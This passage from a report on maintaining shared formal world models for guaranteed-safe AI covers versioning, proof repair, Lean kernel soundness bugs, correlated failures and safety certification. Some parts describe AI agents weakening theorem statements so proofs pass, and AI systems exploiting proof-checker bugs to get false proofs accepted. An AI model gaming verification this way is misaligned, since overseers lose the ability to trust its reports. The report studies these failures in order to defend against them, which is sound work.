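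The study's count of 23 changes of meaning understates the problem because it includes only changes that made something fail. Luan and colleagues did not look for statements that still passed the checker but had the wrong meaning, because finding them requires knowing what each author intended.

### How existing libraries absorb change

Mathlib uses deprecation to keep renames from immediately breaking code. Baanen and colleagues explain that contributors keep the old name for several months with a marker that points to the new one. Code that uses the old name still compiles, with a warning that gives the replacement. Renamed files need a different method, because Lean would stop at the missing import before it could show a warning. Contributors therefore leave a module under the old name that imports the new one, and a linter suggests importing the new module directly.

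Lean has a new release every month. Mathlib's maintainers keep a branch that follows Lean's nightly builds, which spreads the repairs over the month and gives Lean's developers early notice of problems. Contributors mark clumsy workarounds with adaptation notes. When there is no simple fix, they can switch an old feature back on with a compatibility flag. Every week a script counts these notes and flags and posts the totals on the community's chat site. Baanen and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to work on the technical debt that the script counts, so the community also keeps a list of debt that is harder to measure.

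The largest change so far was the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which cannot read Lean 3 code. Mario Carneiro wrote a program that translated what it could, and volunteers ported about a million lines in ten months, roughly a dozen files a day, finishing in the summer of 2023. To keep up this pace, they left more than 5,000 porting notes where a faithful translation had not been possible. In early 2025 three people worked through over two-thirds of the notes, but roughly 1,500 remained later that year, so a library that replaces its foundations may spend longer on the cleanup than on the move.

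When a change to Mathlib breaks code that depends on it, Mathlib's contributors repair the code inside Mathlib, but people who maintain other projects have to repair their own. Many projects therefore pin their dependencies, recording the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib they use and staying on them. *Lean Refactor* (2026) left research-level projects out of its tests across Lean versions because changing the version breaks those projects.

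Isabelle's developers take on more of the work. *Isabelle technology for the Archive of Formal Proofs with application to MMT* (Wenzel, 2019) explains that they "push through" every change to the system and its basic libraries to all the archive's entries. This requires fast rechecking. At the time, checking Isabelle and the whole archive took 74 minutes on a parallel machine and used about 42 hours of processor time. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) acknowledges that the rule puts a burden on the developers. It is still the better rule for world models, because the person who changes a component knows what changed and why. But it covers only dependents inside the library, and others, such as a waterworks' safety proof, may be in files the library's maintainers have never seen.

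Tau Ceti pins a version of Mathlib and updates it continually. Every hour, a program looks for the newest version of Mathlib that has built successfully. It opens one update request and keeps that version as the target while AI workers repair Tau Ceti's code, so they don't have to handle newer changes at the same time. The update must pass a full build, an audit of axioms and a review before it merges, and the next hourly run then picks a new target. People who build on Tau Ceti should pin a tagged version, because the untagged ones have had no security audit.

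Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin proposed a harsher rule for their planned library of AI contributions. At each Lean upgrade, the maintainers would tag the old version, delete every file that no longer compiled, announce the deletions and let AI agents restore the files. thequantummilkman expects that this would regularly remove large parts of the library, and would prefer to keep the statements and mark their proofs as unfinished. A library of safety proofs should also keep the statements, because users learn more from a proof marked as broken than from a missing one.

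### What proof repair can do

One proof repair method handles changes in how a library represents data. Proof assistants often define natural numbers in unary, where each number is either zero or the successor of another number. This suits proofs but makes calculation slow, so an engineer may want to switch a finished library to binary. Converting every binary number back to unary would keep the old theorems usable, but every calculation would still use the slow unary form.

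*Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (Ringer, Porter and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to rewrite the proofs instead. The user supplies a configuration that pairs the parts of one representation with the parts of the other. For unary and binary numbers, it pairs the two zeros, the unary successor with a function that adds one to a binary number, and the rules for induction. The tool replaces each part with its partner, turning a unary proof that n + 0 = n into a binary proof that doesn't mention unary numbers.

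Plante, Paul and colleagues (2026) determined the scope of this method in *Proof Repair and (Co)algebra Equivalences*. They proved that once one of the two types has its induction rules, choosing a configuration amounts to choosing an exact two-way correspondence between the types. They also found that the method doesn't need univalence, an axiom about equivalent types that some proof assistants can't accept, so developers could build such a tool for Lean.

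The method therefore works only when the old and new representations hold the same information. If the tank's author stored the volume as a whole number of liters, the tool could move the proofs from unary to binary numbers but not to real numbers, because most real numbers are not whole numbers. The tool also could not help with a new demand limit, which can make the old theorem false.

General tools search for a new proof regardless of why the old one broke. Sledgehammer, which searches for Isabelle proofs with the help of outside provers, fixed 836 of 1,553 proof errors (54 percent) when Luan and colleagues moved archive proofs from the 2022 version to the 2023 one. For an upgrade two years earlier, it fixed 5 percent. Luan and colleagues suggest that the rates differ because the tool had improved and the errors were different.

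Language models do even better, at least on upgrades. Ilin reports that six Lean upgrades each broke between 2 and 75 percent of the projects in Lean Pool. After the latest upgrade, 97 of 191 projects failed to compile, and AI agents completed 95 of the 97 repair jobs. The agents then had to do more work before the whole archive built together.

Many repairs are trivial. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tested whether proofs about programs still work after someone reorganizes the code. Adding one name to the proof, usually a two-token change on one line, fixed 109 of the 139 failures that the researchers tried it on. Harder proofs benefit when a model can see the error message and try again. In *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026), two such attempts raised a fairly weak prover's success on competition problems from 19.1 to 31.5 percent, though it was writing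 new proofs, not repairing broken ones.

### Repairs that change the theorem

A repair can succeed by changing the statement being proved. The Lean Pool upgrade strengthened some assumptions in supporting results, and Ilin points out that a successful build doesn't guarantee that every statement kept its meaning.

In *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) repair a formal model of a system much like the waterworks. A pump feeds an upper tank, which drains into a lower one, and a controller samples the levels and sets the pump. The researchers wrote the definitions and main theorems first, left ten proofs open and used ChatGPT to look for them. The project grew from nine files to 16 over 59 recorded states, 36 of them broken. Isabelle accepted the final version, which contained no unfinished proofs and no added axioms.

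The researchers compared the later version with their original outline and found that 16 of the 100 original declarations had changed materially. Some changes were harmless or necessary, such as filling in a definition they had left blank. Others weakened the result. The original safety requirement kept each level strictly below the tank's capacity, but the later one allowed a level equal to it. The main theorem was supposed to prove four requirements, but it now assumed three of them.

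Woodcock and colleagues redid the work with CAPRI, a tool that accepts a repair only if Isabelle accepts the proof and a separate program confirms that nothing outside the permitted part of the files has changed. *CAPRI* (2026), which describes the tool, counts a weakened theorem as a "false success" even though Isabelle accepts it. Under these limits, they completed all ten proofs in the original nine files. They still have to prove that the controller's actual operation satisfies the conditions those proofs assume.

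CAPRI checks only which text changed, so people still have to decide whether a permitted change to a definition keeps its meaning.

### Raising the demand limit

Suppose new meter readings show that the waterworks' customers sometimes draw 5.5 m³/h, and the library raises the maximum demand from 5 to 5.5. The level is lowest after a late pump start and a 4-hour power cut, when it is 45 − 4.5d for a maximum demand d. For d = 5.5 this is 20.25 m³, still above the minimum of 20, so an engineer who checked only this number would approve the change.

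The proof also requires that, before the next power cut begins, the pump replace the 4d m³ that customers drew during the last one. This can take 4d/(5.7 − d) hours, which is about 29 hours for d = 5 and 110 hours for d = 5.5. A 10 percent rise in demand has therefore nearly quadrupled the gap the waterworks needs between cuts.

If the power company still promises only 28.6 hours, the first cut can leave 20.25 m³ in the tank, and the pump then adds as little as 5.7 m³ before the second cut. Customers draw 22 m³ during the second cut, so the tank falls below its minimum about an hour into it and ends with about 4 m³.

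The old certificate would still look valid, because its theorem about a limit of 5 m³/h remains true. Rebuilding the proof won't reveal the problem either if the operator has pinned the old version of the component, because pinning blocks corrections to the proof's assumptions along with unwanted changes.

Checking the proof against the new version does reveal it, because the step about recovery between cuts fails. An AI agent told to make the proof check again could simply change 28.6 hours to 110 in the theorem's assumptions, although the power company never promised 110. To keep the original promise, the operator could install a pump that delivers 6.6 m³/h ± 5 percent. Even at its minimum of 6.27 m³/h, this pump replaces the 22 m³ in 28.6 hours, as before. Its maximum of 6.93 m³/h exceeds the 6.3 m³/h that the tank's contract allows, so that contract needs a new version too.

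### A release procedure for world models

A library of world models could combine these practices. Each certificate would list the exact versions of Lean, Mathlib and the components it relies on. Each release would carry a machine-readable label for the type of change, and software would check that the label is correct.

| Type of change | Test before release | Existing certificates |
|---|---|---|
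| Rename | The definition is identical apart from its name | Stay valid; the old name works for some months |
| Equivalent definition | A proof that the old and new versions always agree | Stay valid; agents repair the proofs |
| Narrower range, such as a pump that delivers 5.8 to 6.2 m³/h | A proof that the old range contains the new one | Stay valid, because they cover more than they need to |
| Wider range or new law, to cover other sites | Recheck the dependents that adopt it | Stay valid at the original site |
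| Wider range or new law, because evidence contradicts the old one | Recheck all dependents | Expire unless they pass |

The test for an equivalent definition would have caught the problem with the interval function, because the proof of agreement fails when the limits are in the wrong order. But no program can tell the last two rows apart. A limit of 5.5 m³/h may come from a town with higher water demand that has just joined the library, or from new readings at the original town, so the maintainer has to record the reason for the change.

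The library would then recheck every dependent it knows of. Repair agents could edit proofs, but only people could approve a change to a statement or an assumption. Reviewers could avoid rereading everything by using Che and colleagues' tool, which stores a fingerprint of each reviewed statement and of every definition it depends on. The tool makes the fingerprints after Lean has expanded the notation, so formatting changes don't affect them. On 229 pairs of successive Mathlib versions, the tool marked 118 of 12,898 simulated reviews as needing to be redone. Methods that compared text either missed at least 38 of those or marked at least 13 times as many.

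Under this method, updating Lean or a pinned Mathlib means repeating every review. A world-model library should therefore update them in occasional batches and release new evidence separately, so that an urgent change to a demand limit isn't delayed by an unrelated upgrade.

A certificate must expire when it should even if its owner does nothing. Besides having an expiry date, as models of behavior do, a certificate could require its user to check with the library that no evidence has replaced its assumptions. Users can have several months to adapt to a rename but may have only days to adapt to the new demand limit. Until the operator has a new proof, the valve that holds the outflow to 5 m³/h could keep the old assumption nearly true.

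ARIA's programme calls for a store that could support much of this procedure. Ammann's requirements include a full version history with branches, and merges that compare the structure of models instead of their text. Suppose the power company promises 48 hours between cuts. One team raises the demand limit to 5.2 m³/h, which needs 42 hours between cuts, while another switches to a pump that delivers at least 5.5 m³/h, which needs 40 hours. Each change is safe alone, but together they need 69 hours, more than the company promises. A text merge would accept both changes if they are in different files. In Ammann's store, the merge would fail and identify the constraint that the two changes violate together.

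The store would also check proofs as agents add them and recheck only what a change affects. It would keep certificates beside the models they certify, along with counterexamples to any that fail.

These requirements cover versions and rechecking, but not types of change or expiry dates. A store that guarantees the truth of every theorem in it would keep the old waterworks certificate, because the certificate is still true. Elsewhere in the thesis, Ammann proposes monitors that compare incoming observations with the model while a system runs. A meter reading of 5.3 m³/h would set off such a monitor months before anyone revised the component, and the store could then suspend every certificate that assumes a maximum of 5 m³/h.

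## Limiting the spread of an error in a shared component

Before maintainers can suspend certificates, they have to know which ones an error affects. That depends on where the error is. A safety proof for the waterworks could go wrong in four places:

| Place | Example | What it affects | How people find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The proof checker accepts a false theorem | Possibly every proof that anyone checked with it | Another checker rejects the proof |
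| Definition | "Maximum demand" means an hourly average, so short peaks don't count | Every theorem that uses the definition | Someone reads it closely or fails to prove an expected lemma |
| Empirical content | A pump listed at 5.7 to 6.3 m³/h delivers 4.8 | Every site with that pump, although the theorems stay true | Someone measures the flow |
| Translation into software | The control program can't store a level above 65.5 m³ | Every site that runs the program | Someone tests the real equipment |

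The software error could arise if a programmer stores the level in liters as a 16-bit number, which can be at most 65,535. At 65,536 liters the stored level returns to zero, so the controller never registers 80 m³ (80,000 liters) and the pump runs until the tank overflows. The proof about the controller is correct, but the program behaves differently from the controller in the proof.

A kernel error spreads furthest. More than 9,000 GitHub repositories depended on Lean in June 2026, according to slides by Lean (2026). But a kernel error is also the easiest to recover from, because a corrected checker can recheck the old proofs in minutes or hours. A wrong pump range affects only the sites with that pump, but somebody has to take a measurement at each one.

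### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The guaranteed-safe scheme depends on the kernel to reject incorrect proofs, but in July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted one. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The proof exploited a bug in the kernel, and the kernel reported no extra assumptions.

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes what happened next in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Kumar had published on July 25. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a small example and reported the cause, and the developers pushed a fix one hour later. Lean's release notes list the corrected version under the same date.

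Users who distrust the kernel can recheck a proof with nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but a version about a week old accepted Kumar's proof because of an unrelated bug. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its author had ported that part of the code.

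The security researcher Jonathan Brossard concluded that rechecking with an independent program had not been enough (Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*). De Moura concluded that rechecking still works, since the false proof needed two different bugs and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. De Moura was right about the July case, but a later bug supports Brossard's conclusion. Lean's notes for August 21 describe a false proof that both the kernel and nanoda accepted, this time apparently because both had the same mistake.

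AI found several of these bugs. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one, which Lean fixed on July 22. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more, including the one that nanoda also had. AI also helped people find seven bugs in Rocq's kernel in 2026. De Moura expects more bugs, because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

Some errors were in the software around the kernel. Older versions of the arithmetic library that Lean uses could make it calculate wrongly in rare cases. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to display a false proof of the theorem as correct. The company traced the problem to a function that cuts out pieces of text. According to Lean's notes for the September release that fixed it, the function's compiled code did not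 match its mathematical definition, so this was a translation error inside the proof assistant.

This gives little reason to doubt ordinary proofs. The September notes say that the three bugs Selsam reported need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter only to people who check proofs from sources they don't trust. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless asked to. People building a world-model library would still have to prepare for such attempts, since most of its proofs would come from AI systems whose trustworthiness is in question.

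### Fifty projects with the same error

If 50 projects each have a 1 percent chance of a critical error, the expected number of wrong projects is 0.5, whether or not they share a component. Sharing a component changes how the errors cluster. If the errors are independent, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one project is wrong, but the chance that all 50 are wrong is one in 10¹⁰⁰. If all the risk comes from one shared component, there is a 99 percent chance that every project is right and a 1 percent chance that all 50 are wrong.

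Clustering matters when 50 failures do more than 50 times the harm of one, as they usually do. Suppose the projects are waterworks and the region has enough tanker trucks to supply four towns. Five or more towns would need the trucks at once in about 1 in 7,000 cases if errors were independent, and in 1 in 100 if the error were shared.

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model for cases in between. It splits a component's failure probability p into a share β, from causes that hit every copy at once, and a share 1 − β, from causes that hit one copy at a time. Two redundant safeguards then both fail with a probability of about

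βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose two safeguards each fail once in a thousand times. If a shared cause accounts for 10 percent of each one's failures (a β of 10 percent), the chance that both fail together rises from one in a million to about one in 10,000, and nearly all of that comes from the shared cause. Even with β at 1 percent, joint failures are about 11 times as likely as they would be if the safeguards failed independently.

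β is 0 for the 50 projects with independent errors and 1 for the 50 whose whole risk is in one component. Real projects lie in between, because projects that share a pump model still make their own mistakes elsewhere, and projects that don't share one may copy the same data sheet. The case for separate models therefore depends on how much separate work lowers β.

### How independent separate work is

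In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether independently written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million test cases. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports that each version was extremely reliable on its own. But two or more versions failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

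*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such joint failures to ambiguous specifications that people misread in the same way, and to similar designs and habits of reasoning. All of these would affect people who model the same pump separately.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that an estimate of the reliability of multiple versions must include dependent errors, not that multiple versions are useless. Proponents of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied that some of them had misdescribed it. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently when the required reliability is very high. For example, if a system may fail only once in a billion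 hours, a single test rig would have to run for more than 100,000 years to produce one failure.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Groups of versions were more reliable on average than single programs, but this doesn't show that the versions fail independently. If three versions each fail 1 percent of the time and the majority decides, the group fails about 0.03 percent of the time when failures are independent. If 10 percent of each version's failures are shared by all three (β = 10 percent), the group fails about 0.12 percent of the time. That is about an eighth of the rate for a single version, but four times the rate for independent failures.

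Climate models show the same effect on a larger scale. Reto Knutti and colleagues (2013) found that most are closely tied to their predecessors and that some share code with models from other centers. Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler (2011) compared 24 models and estimated that they contained about as much distinct information as eight independent ones. Some of the similarity remained after they accounted for some models coming from the same center.

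Even a small correlation between models' errors can remove much of the benefit of averaging the models. If the errors of n models have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is only as accurate as the mean of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. For 24 models, a correlation of 0.09 reduces the effective number to about eight.

Shared ancestry also weakens tests. Climate scientists often check whether a pattern found in one generation of models holds in the next. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) warns that this test isn't fully independent if modeling centers keep much of their code, though it adds that many cloud schemes in the latest generation are new. *Transferring climate change physical knowledge* (2023) treats each of 22 models in turn as the real climate and predicts it from the others. This test is too easy if a close relative of the chosen model stays in the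 training set, so it helps that the study lists the atmosphere model each of the 22 descends from.

### More users find more errors

The figure of 0.5 is based on the assumption that nobody finds any errors, so it leaves out an advantage of sharing. Suppose that each project has a 5 percent chance per year of noticing a given error in a component it uses, and that everyone who shares the component gets the correction at once. Fifty projects could then notice an error in a shared model, compared with one for a separate model.

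| | Expected number wrong, separate | Expected number wrong, shared | Chance of five or more wrong, separate | Chance of five or more wrong, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 in 6,900 | 1 in 100 |
| After one year | 0.48 | 0.04 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 1,300 |
| After two years | 0.45 | 0.003 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 17,000 |

After one year, sharing has cut the expected number of wrong projects by a factor of 12, but a regional disaster is still more likely with the shared model than without it. After two years, the shared model has both fewer expected wrong projects and a lower chance of a regional disaster.

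The result depends heavily on how easily users notice the error. If each user has only a 0.5 percent chance per year of noticing it, the chance that all 50 models are still wrong after two years is about 61 percent, far worse than with separate models. A pump that delivers too little on every hot day is easy to notice. An error that matters only during a four-hour power cut may go unnoticed until a cut happens, when it affects every town that loses power.

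A shared model works better when errors show up in ordinary use, users report them and corrections arrive quickly. Separate models work better when an error appears only in an emergency, when an attacker is looking for it, or when a region can't cope with many failures at once, provided that the teams building them don't all make the same mistake. A library could share its equations and proofs as widely as possible but keep more than one model of rare events such as long power cuts.

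### Tracing and duplicating components

To warn users of an error, maintainers need a record of what depends on each component. A waterworks operator who uses a tank component may not know who wrote the pump component it imports. The record should also list the documents each component is based on, because two pump models can contain the same error from one data sheet without either importing the other.

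A second implementation protects against errors in the kernel. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) names three defenses: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. Testing tends to miss these errors because developers rarely test for a mistake they haven't thought of. Lean's official collection now has 36 checkers, according to Breitner, but they are not all independent, since lean4lean includes ported code.

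A checker can also be formally verified. Breitner's con-leche, for example, has a proof, relative to set theory, that it can never accept a false theorem. That proof needs checking too, which other programs can do. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* reports that nanoda accepted con-leche's own files in 85 seconds.

The Lean and Mathlib communities used all these defenses in November, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that volunteers exported the proof as plain data so that no code hidden in the source files could interfere with the check. Lean's own kernel, con-leche, another verified checker and several independent ones accepted it. Two other tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly the statement in Mathlib, which experts had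 already reviewed. The communities certified the proof a day after its release.

Duplication is harder to use against other kinds of error. Two people can define "maximum demand" separately and prove that their definitions agree, which would catch a slip but not a misreading they share. For empirical content, the library can keep rival components and ask operators to prove safety with each. If one team's model limits demand to 5 m³/h and another's to 5.5, the safety proof for the waterworks succeeds with the first and fails with the second. The operator then knows that this disagreement matters and can pay for better meter readings. The drawback is that controllers must be proved safe even with the most pessimistic component, so a library would need a way to retire components that measurements have refuted.

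### Advisories, recall and rechecking

Users learn from an advisory what is wrong and whether it affects them. Lean's notes for August 10 are a good example. They list five confirmed soundness bugs and mark whether each affected users of comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Only two did, so those users could see which fixes were urgent for them.

The July bug shows what can go wrong without an established reporting channel. Brossard found that the Lean project had no security policy and had not turned on private reporting, and posted the advisory to a public mailing list on August 2. The advisory listed versions up to 4.31.0 as affected and no stable release as containing the fix, although Lean had released the fix in version 4.32.2 on July 28. The formal vulnerability record, VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure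 Projections* (2026), came out on August 20 and lists every version before 4.32.2 as affected. Until then, a user of version 4.32.1 could have read the advisory and wrongly concluded that they were safe.

An advisory also needs to say what to do when there is no fix yet. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* says only that no fix is available for one Rocq flaw. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* is more helpful about another unfixed flaw, reporting that Rocq's built-in audit misses it but Rocq's separate checker catches it. The Rocq developers keep a public list of critical bugs that goes back to version 8.0 and includes unfixed ones.

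For the worn pump, the advisory could recommend temporarily limiting the outlet valve to 4.1 m³/h instead of 5. A pump that delivers 4.8 m³/h would then exceed the outflow by at least 0.7 m³ an hour, as the safety proof requires. Customers would get less water on hot days until someone repaired the pump. The maintainers should tell operators before they tell the public, because an attacker could use the advisory to learn which towns might run dry after a power cut.

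Recall means withdrawing the faulty version and getting a corrected one to everyone who has it. Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, did this for a Rocq bug that allowed proofs of false statements. Vasilev (2026) opened the case, *CVE-2026-72705 rocq*, on August 24. On one Fedora version, the update contained six packages, including the floating-point library Flocq, because packages built with the old Rocq had to be updated too. The corrected packages reached users on October 6 and 7, about six weeks after the case opened. Fedora could find the affected packages because it keeps a record of which ones depend on Rocq.

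Six weeks is too long to wait when a component keeps a town supplied with water. If certificates needed regular confirmation from the library, the maintainers could act the same day.

The last step is to recheck everything that used the faulty part. After a kernel bug this is quick, since nanoda rechecks all of Mathlib in 16 minutes. Andrew Sutherland's log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), shows that nanoda checked that proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and con-leche in just over three minutes on 64.

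The log also shows that old proofs and checkers aren't always compatible. The con-leche release that came with Lean 4.36 declined the proof because the proof used a construction that con-leche didn't support, and the lean4lean release that came with the same version couldn't read the older core library the proof was built on. Neither result meant that the proof was wrong. A library should therefore store each proof with a checker that can read it, and record "unable to check" separately from "rejected". Otherwise, a recheck after a kernel bug could raise false alarms about many sound certificates.

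Engineers have to recheck the 50 pumps in person, but the maintainers could work out which to visit first by rerunning every waterworks proof with the pump's minimum lowered from 5.7 to 4.8 m³/h. The proof would still hold for a town where customers never draw more than 4.1 m³/h, so engineers could check its pump later. They would go first to the towns where the proof fails.

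## Qualifying a reused component for a safety-critical system

The operator may need a regulator's permission before an AI system runs the waterworks, even when every pump delivers its listed flow and every proof checks. Regulators usually approve one version of a component for one stated use, and whoever builds the larger system has to show that their use matches. Approval is tied to a use because the danger depends on it. If the library's range for a pump's flow is 10 percent too high, someone planning next month's electricity bill loses a little money, but a town whose controller relies on that range may run out of water. Examining the component alone therefore can't settle whether it is good enough.

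### Ariane 5

The standard example is the European rocket Ariane 5, which broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on June 4, 1996. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to the unit that measured the rocket's orientation and motion. Its software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had never failed in this way.

One function in that software aligned the sensors before launch. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, because this let earlier rockets restart quickly if the countdown stopped at the last moment. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the engineers left it in. The function calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can be at most 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value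 exceeded that limit and the unit's computer shut down. The backup unit, with identical hardware and software, had shut down for the same reason a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions.

Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that physical limits or large margins kept the values safe. They were right about the velocity variable on Ariane 4. But the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. Simulations of the whole flight used a software stand-in for the unit, partly because the engineers considered the unit already fully qualified.

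A contract check would have needed both the component's limit and the range of values on the new rocket, and neither was in the specification. Lions's board wanted to require a declaration of limits for every mission-critical device and to include trajectory data in specifications and tests. Proving in a proof assistant that the conversion never fails would require engineers to state the limit as a hypothesis. The rocket's builders would still have to supply the trajectory.

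### Aviation

Aircraft software has to meet the objectives in DO-178C, an industry standard that regulators accept. The number of objectives depends on how much harm a failure could do, and ranges from 71 at Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to none at Level E. *Reusable Software Components* (FAA, 2004), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how a supplier can earn credit toward these objectives once and reuse it. Before then, suppliers had no procedure for carrying accepted evidence directly from one company's project to another's. The FAA still lists the circular as active, although it refers to DO-178B, the previous version of the standard.

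The supplier first writes a plan that lists, for each objective, whether it seeks full, partial or no credit, what it assumes about the use, and what work remains for the integrator, the company that builds the component into a larger system. The supplier then hands over the requirements, design, code, test results, an interface description, and a list of unsolved problems and their possible effects on safety. A supplier that wants to keep its source code from customers can put it in escrow, but the FAA must be able to inspect it.

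The integrator has to confirm each assumption, judge whether the unsolved problems matter in its aircraft, and meet the remaining objectives. It normally has to repeat the timing and memory analyses and test the component with its own hardware and software. A ticket from the open-source operating system RTEMS, *Consider FAA AC 20-148* (Huber), shows why a supplier can't do all this in advance. Engineers usually require an operation to finish within a fixed time, which is hard to promise for software that runs on many different processors.

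The FAA writes an acceptance letter for a reusable component only after it has approved a first product that contains it. The letter lists the component's version, limits and assumptions, and states that acceptance is "not approval in any other project". It covers only the unchanged component, and later users can rely on it without another full review if they stay within the component's limits and no new concerns arise. A safety order against any one system that contains the component may also end the component's status as reusable. Suppliers therefore have to keep a list of everyone who uses it, and the maintainers of a world-model library would have to do the same.

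When the circular was new, Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) reported that companies were still weighing its costs against uncertain benefits. The rule on changes would be especially burdensome for a library that releases often, because a safety-critical user would have to stay on an old version or repeat the acceptance.

A companion document, DO-330, covers the tools that engineers use to write and check the software. Its strictest requirements apply to tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, because those tools could insert an error. A proof assistant can only fail to detect one, so it falls into one of the two least demanding of the five levels. *seL4 Proofs & Certification*, by the seL4 Foundation, argues that Isabelle should be able to qualify, but the Foundation knows of nobody who has taken it through the process.

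### Cars and industrial plants

The supplier of a chip or operating system for cars often doesn't know which car its product will end up in. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, therefore lets suppliers develop a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes a plausible car, writes down the safety requirements that car would place on the element, and develops the element to meet them. It then gives the car maker a list of its assumptions and the evidence that the element meets the requirements. The car maker compares each assumption with the real car. If one is false, it must change the car, get the element changed, or show that the difference is harmless.

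Someone who writes a pump component might assume that the pump works against a pressure of at most 4 bar, and publish a flow range that starts at 5.7 m³/h. In a hilltop town where the pump works against 6 bar, it may deliver less than that, so the operator can't use the published range, even though every theorem about it is correct.

ISO 26262 has a separate procedure for qualifying existing software that was not developed to the standard. It requires specifying what the software does and how it responds to abnormal inputs, listing its known errors, and testing it against the specification. The qualification covers only the unchanged software under the conditions considered.

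IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems on which ISO 26262 is based, allows three kinds of evidence for reused software. The supplier may have followed the standard from the start, an assessor may examine the software afterward and fill the gaps in its evidence, or the software may qualify as "proven in use" based on its operating record. In every case the user must receive a safety manual describing the software's configuration, its limits and what the user must do. Kry10, a company whose operating system is built on the verified seL4 kernel, has written such a manual. The manual explains how to protect safety functions from hazards such as faulty inputs and corrupted memory, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026).

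### How much operation proves reliability

Relying on an operating record avoids having to reconstruct how the software was made, but it takes a very long record to show a very low failure rate. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below λ, an engineer needs a record with no dangerous failures that is long enough to make this chance at most 5 percent. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives T = (ln 20)/λ, or about 3/λ.

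For equipment in continuous use, the strictest level of IEC 61508 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. To show that a component meets this limit, the engineer needs about 300 million hours of use without a dangerous failure, equivalent to 3,400 devices running for ten years. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 470 million hours. If no failures are reported but users report only half of those that occur, the 300 million hours doubles to 600 million.

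The 50 waterworks that share a pump model would together accumulate about 438,000 hours of operation in a year. A year without failures would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that an average site fails less than once in 17 years.

ISO 26262 has its own version of this argument, which requires 70 percent confidence, or about 1.2/λ hours without an incident. For the most dangerous hazards, where λ is one in a billion per hour, that is still 1.2 billion hours, or more than three million car-years at an hour of driving a day.

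All these hours must come from comparable conditions, because software fails when its inputs reach a fault, not through random wear. Hours in which the inputs couldn't reach a fault provide no evidence about it. No number of Ariane 4 flights could have shown that the software would cope with Ariane 5's velocity. For a component that matters only during power cuts, the engineer should count cuts instead of hours. Showing that it fails in fewer than one cut in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cuts without a failure. If each of the 50 towns has two cuts a year, that will take 30 years.

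The hours must also come from the same version, unless someone shows that the differences don't matter. Formal components have an advantage here, because a machine-checked proof that the old and new versions always give the same results would be a strong reason to count the old version's hours toward the new one.

### Standards for models

The rules so far were written mainly for software and equipment. NASA also has a standard for models, which grew out of the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. A piece of foam hit the shuttle's wing during launch, and engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater. Like the Ariane software, Crater had been useful within its original range, but the tests behind it had used pieces of about 3 cubic inches, and the engineers estimated this piece at 1,920 cubic inches. The damaged wing failed on re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

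Under NASA-STD-7009, which first appeared in 2008, analysts score a model on eight factors, including its validation, the origin of its input data and its history of use. They must also warn decision-makers if they have used the model outside its stated limits.

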